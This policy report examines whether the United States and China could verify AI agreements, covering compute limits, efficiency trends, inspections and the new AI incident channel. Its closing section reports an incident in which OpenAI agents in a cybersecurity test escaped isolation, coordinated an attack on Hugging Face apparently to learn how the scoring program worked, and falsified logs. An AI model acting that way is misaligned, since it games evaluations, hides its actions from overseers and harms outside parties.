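Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions. Harack and colleagues want a system that would work even if a treaty covered secret military uses of AI, which inspectors could not examine freely. If the United States and China allowed much more intrusive visits than they do now, verification in the near term would be more plausible.

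The reports also disagree about how much intelligence work could verify. Baker and colleagues think it could in principle check every part of an agreement, though they are unsure how reliably. Harack and colleagues give it a smaller role, because a state cannot reliably learn the details of a rival's computing without cooperation. Spies may well discover a secret project, but would find it much harder to show that a million declared chips did nothing forbidden.

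The four reports share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be. Aaron Scher worked on his own report and the one led by Harack, and Miles Brundage contributed to Harack's and Baker's. None of the four reports includes a test of a complete system.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known sites and less on finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. Registering new chips early would help, since inspectors would not have to find those chips later.

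The estimates of two and five years count from the start of a serious effort, and research funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for add-on chip devices, and funders expected to spend a further $2 million to $10 million on related hardware from 2025. Kimpson's experiment shows that researchers can now test parts of the idea in a laboratory, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work together in a data centre whose operator is trying to defeat them.

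## Why a limit on computing power could miss a breakthrough

Even if inspectors could count every operation in every data centre, a limit on computing power would miss much of what makes AI more capable. Training becomes more efficient every year. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, use more computing power for each answer, train it on another model's answers, or obtain a finished model without training one.

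Suppose two states ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and never change the limit. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the limit two years later will achieve what took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when they signed. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 16-fold growth it is 2.6 × 10²⁸. With the chips assumed earlier, a run at the limit takes about 28,900 chips for 100 days. After two years, those chips would do the work of 260,000, one million or 7.4 million chips at the time of signing, depending on the growth rate. The last figure is more than a third of the world's frontier AI chips today.

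### Where the estimates come from

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the study's main result, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The study covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text.

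The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then described a model's capability C as

C = k log F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak point is k, because the estimate rests on three families of four models each. Two of the families imply annual factors of four and five, and the newest implies 20. The full range for the factor runs from one, which would mean no progress, to 50.

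MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) bases the 16-fold estimate on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of capability, the author drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median line implies 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment implies about 60-fold. The lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models can change the result. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

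The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure leaves out everything after pre-training. Ho and colleagues dropped models that they knew had learned from a stronger model's answers, while MIRI kept them. MIRI also mostly ignores the compute used after pre-training and to produce each answer, so recent models seem to need less compute than they do. All the estimates rely on limited data, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, estimates about tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

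MIRI measured how quickly developers can repeat an existing result with less compute. A follower can learn from the leader's model and knows that the goal is possible, so the figure of 2.6 × 10²⁸ probably overstates the new capabilities that a training run at the limit could reach. The 16-fold rate is a better guide to how soon a much smaller project could match an existing model.

### Training after the main run

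After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the method raised early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

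This gain can take little compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts post-training at less than 10 percent of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models it covers, although xAI's Grok 4 used a lot. The author believes this but has little public data to go on. If it is right, counting post-training towards the limit would hardly help, because a developer could make room for it by shrinking the pre-training run by about 9 percent. Counting it would matter more if later models use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

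The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the gap between the two is about a year of progress at the frontier. A limit set between their training compute levels would have allowed GPT-5 but banned the weaker GPT-4.5.

Better training data may explain much of this kind of progress. Epoch AI notes that leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A limit on computing operations does not restrict the data a model learns from. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but accept that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and the use of finished models.

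### More computing for each answer

A finished model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or tries several solutions. With no extra training, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort as it did at low effort.

Developers can trade off the compute used in training against the compute used for each answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that they can cut the compute per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much in training. A treaty that limited training runs would encourage the reverse, because a developer could recover some of the lost capability by using more compute for each answer.

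The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model needed roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it was more expensive to use because its answers were much longer. A treaty that counted only training compute would reflect the saving but not the higher cost of use.

Models also need less and less computing power to produce answers of the same quality. Tadepalli cites research on publicly available models which found that, after allowing for better hardware, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, the same chips could produce ten times as many answers of equal quality after two years. MIRI's author thinks the cost of use already matters little for dangerous tasks, citing a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for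 about $24 each. A commenter on the post replied that costs still matter for the hardest tasks that models can do. If so, a state would need many chips to use its best model for those tasks.

### Learning from another model

Distillation can save most of the compute in a training run. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and developers seldom disclose enough to repeat the calculation for new models. In a more recent but less direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better on a general knowledge test than GPT-3, which took the same training compute. The difference implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year, and distillation may account for some of that growth.

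When a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, a treaty would have to specify whether the larger model's compute counts toward the limit. Developers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Under that rule, a state could declare a modest training run and end up with a model nearly as capable as one far above the limit. If the treaty also counted the larger model's compute, even a small translation program might break the limit if it had learned from a large model. Inspectors would also need to know where the training data came from, which they could not tell from the number of operations.

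Distillation can spread a breakthrough by letting a developer reproduce an existing capability with less computing power, but it does not by itself take a model beyond the best one available to learn from. It would therefore mostly help whichever of the United States and China was behind.

### Stolen and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them has the model without training it, so theft can reduce the compute needed from 10²⁶ FLOP to zero. The weights can fit on a portable drive. Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion of them, which take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each.

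Theft would make an apparent violation harder to interpret. If American intelligence found that China was using a model beyond anything its declared runs could have produced, China might have trained it in secret, stolen it or found a better method. Only secret training would break a limit on training. Limits on new runs would also make models trained before the treaty more valuable to steal. Scher and Thiergart want work on protecting weights to start early. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. They also think strong protection of weights and strict controls on chip exports could, for a time, let the United States control frontier AI through domestic law alone.

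Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as Meta and Alibaba did with the models above. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind a company in a third country that did the same, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have copies. The two states could ban publication at home, but this would hurt companies and researchers who rely on open models.

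Open weights also help arms control, because a rival can test the model directly instead of relying on spies or the developer's word. Publishing the weights gives both states the same model, which makes a one-sided breakthrough less likely. But it also gives the model to everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

### Whether new methods need large runs

A compute limit might also slow efficiency gains, if developers need large runs to find better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without past improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Bigger gains came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the older design it replaced when both were trained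 with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Much of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore come from a few old ideas that work better in larger training runs, and it would slow if a treaty stopped the runs from growing. Tadepalli calculates from this research that gains independent of scale are only about 9 percent a year. At that rate, after two years, a run at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve what would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit was set.

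That is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from runs of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³, and did not test improvements made after pre-training. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would also allow runs a thousand times larger than 10²³, so developers could still discover a method that works only at large scale, as long as it works below the limit.

Other evidence also suggests that large experiments matter. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

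AI that does AI research could weaken this reply. Tadepalli asks whether such systems could make progress accelerate without more chips or people. This would require AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and each doubling of total research effort to more than double efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a doubling of effort raises efficiency 2.1-fold, just above that threshold. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns is not a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute would prevent the acceleration. The Epoch AI piece predicts that this bottleneck will be strong, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that, if AI automates the research, efficiency will rise something like 100,000-fold in one year, which would make a fixed limit useless within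 months.

If past trends continue, a limit would still slow progress considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 25-fold over two years, and a limit would stop that growth. Tadepalli offers another way to estimate the effect. METR's time horizon for leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and one study attributes 46 percent of its growth to better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace while compute stayed fixed, the horizon would double about every 285 days. It would grow about sixfold in two years, compared with 48-fold without a limit.

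### Whether wide use needs chips

A state that trained or stole a powerful model would still need chips to run it. Mitre's example was a model that could do the work of a million programmers. If one chip could do the work of ten programmers (an invented figure), the state would need 100,000 chips and about 140 megawatts. Satellites could easily detect a site of that size. But if the computing needed per answer fell 3.2-fold a year, after two years the same work would need about 9,600 chips and 13.5 megawatts, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

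Some military uses would need far fewer chips from the start. A state might want a model to find a handful of weaknesses in a rival's command network, or to search satellite images for missile launchers. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether frontier AI must run at large scale to be dangerous. Most of their verification methods would not reliably detect small-scale use, though security features inside chips and taps on network cables might.

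### Lowering the limit on a schedule

States could keep the permitted capability roughly constant by lowering the limit as efficiency grows. The table shows what a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to become after two years, assuming the same chips and 100-day run as before. The fourth column gives the largest possible number of sites that could each break the limit alone, calculated by dividing the world's 20.2 million frontier chips by the number each site would need. The last column gives the number of chips inspectors would have to check at random from a register of one million to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that the chips for one such run were missing.

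| Limit in FLOP | Chips needed | Power | Most sites able to break it alone | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ at signing | 28,900 | 40 megawatts | 700 | 100 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ (threefold growth) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 6,300 | 930 |
| 2.8 × 10²⁴ (sixfold growth) | 800 | 1.1 megawatts | 25,000 | 3,700 |
| 3.9 × 10²³ (16-fold growth) | 110 | 0.16 megawatts | 180,000 | 26,500 |

After two years, even at the slowest of these rates, a site able to break the limit would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. At the fastest rate, inspectors would have to look for about 110 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building. Real sites vary in size, so fewer of them would matter than the table suggests. But several small sites could train a model together, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

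A very low limit would also affect people the treaty was not meant to cover. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for months. They warn that much lower limits could extend inspections to small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. Universities and hospitals might have to report ordinary work. Small violations would also be harder to distinguish from measurement errors.

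The two states would have to choose how fast to lower the limit without knowing how fast efficiency will grow. If they lowered it threefold a year while efficiency grew 16-fold, a training run at the limit would have 28 times as much effective compute after two years as when they signed. The opposite mistake would make the limit 28 times stricter than they intended over the same period. They could instead review the limit every year and set it by testing what models near it can do. But they would then have to agree on the tests, which a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

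## Why states resist the inspections that verification needs

Two states that lowered a compute limit every year would have to let inspectors into more sites, including smaller ones. A government might refuse these inspections even if it meant to keep the agreement, because the evidence that it is complying could also help a rival attack it. An American inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would also learn how much computing power China could use in a war.

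### Too little transparency or too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives them the same balance of power for less money. People usually blame the lack of such deals on fear of secret cheating. But a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so there must be a reason why states rarely do this. Coe and Vaynman's explanation has five steps:

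1. A state will keep an agreement only if its rival would probably detect cheating in time to respond.
2. The rival therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring, which rises with how much the state could gain by cheating and how quickly.
3. If satellites and spies cannot provide that level, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also discover its weaknesses.
4. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement.
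5. If the rival needs more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

Their model gives a formula for the minimum. If future gains count as much as present ones, a state will not cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the rival caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying.

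If S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent, the rival needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If λ is 15 percent, it needs about 76 percent. Suppose also that inspections able to detect more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack. An agreement is then possible when λ is 10 percent, with a detection rate between 44 and 60 percent, but not when λ is 15 percent. Faster AI development could have the same effect as a higher λ, because a secret project might succeed before anyone noticed it.

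The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because the rival would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Engineers could therefore help by reducing what else inspections reveal, even without making them better at detecting cheating.

### Warships, palaces and missile factories

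Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily watch shipyards, where construction took years. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, limits that would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government today might similarly refuse a chip count because it had fewer working chips than its rival believed.

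Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The case shows why a refusal of access under an AI treaty should not be treated as proof of a violation.

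The third period, the Cold War, includes one success, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify the ban, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty was more limited. American negotiators proposed inspecting only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the system would detect enough.

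These cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is important. But it may not be the main obstacle between the United States and China. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that arms control fails because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before the risk of spying matters. The Geneva talks of 2024 support this view, since China already suspected that a limit on AI would be a trap, and no one has reported that the talks reached the subject of inspections.

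### Where AI data centres fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that affect how hard a technology is to limit. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors must look. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to discover secrets unrelated to the agreement.

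The table rates five technologies on these properties. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI data centres, so those entries are a judgment based on the monitoring evidence.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Breadth of use | Agreements so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos since about 1970 | Easy | Narrow | Several, with a mix of verification methods |
| Nuclear fuel production | Hard | Narrow | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
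| Large warships | Easy | Wide | Treaties that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| Biological agents since 1953 | Hard | Wide in industry, narrow in armed forces | A convention without verification procedures |
| AI data centres | Building easy to see, its work hard to identify | Wide in both | None |

A technology can become easier or harder to limit. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, which made them easier to limit. Satellites became harder to limit as more industries and military units came to depend on them, and many civilian spacecraft could have served as weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and the Soviet Union even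 wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be hardest for AI, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They recommend limiting how states use AI, although a rival could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

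A compute limit could avoid part of the problem by covering civilian and military training runs equally, so that inspectors would need to know a run's size but not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when states could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify military ones, though this would obviously have harmed the civilian economy. But inspectors of a compute limit would still have to enter buildings that are also used for commercial and intelligence work. Mark Daley, an AI professor at Canada's Western University, therefore places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

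### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme after joining it. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley points out, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Governments tried and failed to add verification procedures, partly because they disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefence research and export controls.

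States accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, after companies had pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as modern biotechnology, because both have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones, and both are common in industry but narrowly used by armed forces. These two properties therefore cannot fully explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Chemical inspections are an encouraging precedent for AI, but inspectors of data centres would probably come across more military secrets than chemical inspectors do.

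### Three inspections or seven

Even if states accept inspections, they have to decide how many are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, according to Daley. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites.

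Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure) and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, inspectors would have a 3 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 percent chance with seven. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27 percent with three visits and 53 percent with seven. Real inspectors could do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Governments would still have to judge whether a 27 percent chance of exposure was enough to deter cheating, and whether four more visits were worth the spying they would allow.

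Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five might not have saved the talks. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Politicians could also use technical doubts to support the position they already held. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, writes that opponents of a test ban emphasised this possibility, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and the consequences of being caught.

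A compute limit would raise the same kind of question. Inspectors who could not account for all the chips' working time might miss a small hidden run. Engineers can estimate how often such a run would go undetected, but governments must decide how much that matters. Daley expects opponents to cite every possible evasion as proof that the whole agreement cannot be verified. He suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on which evasions to test and have independent teams repeat the tests. This would make it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever agreement seemed close.

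### China's objection to tracking chips

China has already objected to one form of chip monitoring. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia and demanded an explanation of alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Backdoors are hidden ways to track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

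The regulator also complained that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took this as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require location checks on advanced American chips to prevent smuggling. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature, but this does not show that the H20 contained it. Nvidia's denial is not independent evidence either, since the company wanted to sell the chips.

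The objection fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Tracking a chip would reveal little compared with inspecting what it computes, but it could still help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or attack. A remote shutdown feature would be much worse for China, because the United States could use it to disable Chinese computing.

This dispute is a weak test of whether China would accept monitoring under a treaty. The bill would have helped the United States enforce export controls without offering China anything in return, so in the model's terms China would have borne the risk without receiving any of S. The dispute also came during a trade conflict. Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* reports that the American government restricted H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July. China might have wanted bargaining power, or more customers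 for its own chips. It could view equal checks on both countries' chips quite differently, though it would probably still reject equipment that only Americans had designed and controlled.

### How better monitoring could prevent agreement

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China each to declare every large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of the other's progress.

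The same reports could reveal much more than the size of a run. Their timing might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. AI could combine these details with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use. It could also uncover secrets years later in reports that seemed harmless when the state provided them.

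A state that feared this would hand over less data. Its rival would then be less certain that the state was complying, and treaty opponents in the rival's capital could demand more access, which would make the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis reduces how much data inspectors need, but it also reduces how much a state can safely provide. If the safe amount falls faster, there is less room for agreement. Daley shows that this could happen but has no measurements of which would fall faster.

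His argument applies less to monitoring that needs no permission. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman explains that better satellites can make agreements easier, because a rival can use them whether or not the state signs anything. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of the early 1970s possible, after the failure in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the visible differences that had developed between missiles and space rockets. States could verify those limits without inspectors. A compute limit would be harder to verify, since satellites cannot show what chips are doing.

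Daley also recognises that monitoring would not help if one side did not want an agreement. A state that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball, and their owner wants to prove that the colours differ. The inspector hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks the owner whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the owner would have to guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

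Researchers have worked on similar methods to confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without revealing their design. A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below the limit without showing anyone the code or data. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) write in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that such proofs still take a great deal of computing for AI, and they expect only narrow uses unless there is a breakthrough. A proof about one run would also not show that the developer had declared every run.

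Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six small verification tasks. This is evidence that engineers can measure such disclosure, but it does not show that a full inspection system could stop a state from using inspections to learn its rival's secrets.

### Equipment that both sides control

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose putting a security processor on each AI chip. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules without sending details to anyone, and would block work that broke them. Both sides could examine the published design, and several parties would have to approve any change to the rules. If someone tampered with the processor, it would disable the chip.

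China might prefer a device with a published design to an American tracking device, because it could inspect the design and might be able to refuse changes. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so each side would also want to take apart randomly chosen devices. The device could still stop a country's chips from working, which was one of China's complaints about the H20. Companies have used tamper-resistant enclosures for more than 20 years, but the complete system is only a proposal, and Ammann is one of its designers.

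The sensor devised for the missile factory is a better-tested precedent, because two rivals accepted that approach in a treaty. But missiles are easier to detect than forbidden training runs, because a missile is large and has to leave the factory, while a training run can take place without anything leaving the building.

Two states could also let a neutral organisation monitor them and report only whether each was complying. Both would have to trust it to report violations and keep their other secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that their secrets would be safe.

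### Limits on questions and stored data

A verification system that gives only yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if inspectors may keep asking questions. Suppose a state wants to hide the number of chips at a site, and the number could fall in any of 1,024 ranges. An inspector who can ask whether the number is above any chosen value needs only ten answers to find the right range, because each answer can rule out half the remaining ranges (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An agreement would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

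Daley wants limits on how long inspectors keep data, and records that let the inspected state check what they collected and how they used it. Vaynman similarly argues that a state needs proof of what its rival's equipment can collect. Her example is a camera with a fixed resolution, which could show enough to verify the agreement but no more. But the rival may have to reveal how its equipment works to provide that proof. Proving that nobody has kept a copy of the data is also practically impossible, so data that never leaves the site is safer than data that inspectors have promised to delete.

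Inspectors could also examine only the relevant part of a system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes this for weapons such as drones. An inspector would check only that AI could not control the part that uses force. CSET says more research is needed to establish whether this is practical. This approach would probably protect fewer secrets in nuclear command and control, because an inspector would have to examine the launch channel itself.

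## What the United States and China could agree on

The United States and China have agreed on one measure that sets no limits on AI, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Such measures need hardly any inspection, so they avoid most of the fear of spying that makes stronger agreements difficult. The two countries could go further by announcing large training runs in advance, capping the size of those runs or slowing their growth, or halting frontier development. They could also forgo a treaty and threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

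The entries on detection in the table are judgments based on the monitoring methods described above, many of which are still designs.

| Design | What it limits | What a state must verify | When a breach would show | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue | Nothing | Very little, but each government must learn of incidents at home | Perhaps only when the victim finds the damage | Complaints, or silence on the line |
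| Advance notice of training runs | Secrecy about large runs | That no large run goes undeclared | During the run at a known site, later at a hidden one | A demand for an explanation, or an end to notices |
| Cap or slower pace | The size of new runs | The size of every large run and the work of the remaining chips | During the run if inspectors are on site | The other side resumes its own growth |
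| Halt | Frontier training and some research | Where nearly all AI chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | When chips go missing, but perhaps never for a small project | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Threatened sabotage | A bid for dominance | How close the rival is and where its project is | Whenever spies find out | Sabotage, and possibly retaliation |

### How the incident channel came about

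Xi and his foreign minister wanted an emergency channel for AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. Trump's officials showed little interest at first in continuing Biden's talks. They changed their minds in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. Days before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the summit to "open up a conversation" about a channel, but had not decided how formal it should be.

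Four months later, the United States was still proposing a dialogue for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. The American side suggested it when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to War on the Rocks (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations that month.

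Trump and Xi then approved a dialogue and a separate channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue, which the fact sheet calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," will cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports both the dialogue and the channel. Both governments spoke of the "next" exchange or round, so they probably count the September talks as the first.

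Bessent said in November that the dialogue existed and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had published a definition of an incident or said who would answer the calls.

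Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety risks at the Shenzhen summit, but it mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working channel. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. The public evidence therefore indicates that the two countries held one round of talks in September and agreed to build a channel, but it does not show that the November round took place or that the channel works.

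A working group of the US and Chinese militaries on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post. The group deals with military crises in general, so it could be useful if an AI error caused one.

### What would trigger a call

A breach in July 2026 shows how difficult the first call could be. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

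The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

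If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, China might have seen hundreds of coordinated programs covering their tracks, much like an attack by a state. The United States could not have called to explain, because OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended. China would have had to call first, and an honest American official could only have promised to investigate.

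That promise might still have delayed retaliation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

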